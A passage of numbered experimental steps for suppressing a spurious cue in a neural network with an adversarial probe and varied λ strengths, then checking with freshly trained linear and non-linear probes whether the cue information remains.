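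2. Train the suppressing probe on data in which the cue and the correct answer are independent. Otherwise it may suppress the task too.
3. Train with several strengths of λ, including zero, and several random seeds for each. Add a run with λ positive to check that any gain doesn't come merely from the extra data.
4. Compare true accuracy and hint agreement with those at λ = 0. Suppression has worked if accuracy on conflict items rises, hint agreement falls, and accuracy on items without the cue holds up. If hint agreement falls but accuracy on items without the cue falls too, the method has probably damaged the task features.
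5. Apply the same method to a model that never learned the cue. If that model starts to follow the cue, the method isn't safe to use.
6. Freeze the network and train new probes from scratch, at least one linear and one non-linear, on data where the cue and the answer are independent. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data in this way because a probe for gender could otherwise score well just by reading sentiment. Compare the results with the same probes on the untreated network.
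7. If the new probes can still read the cue but behaviour has improved, keep the model and record that the information remains. Repeat the behavioural test after any further training, since the model may learn to use the cue again.
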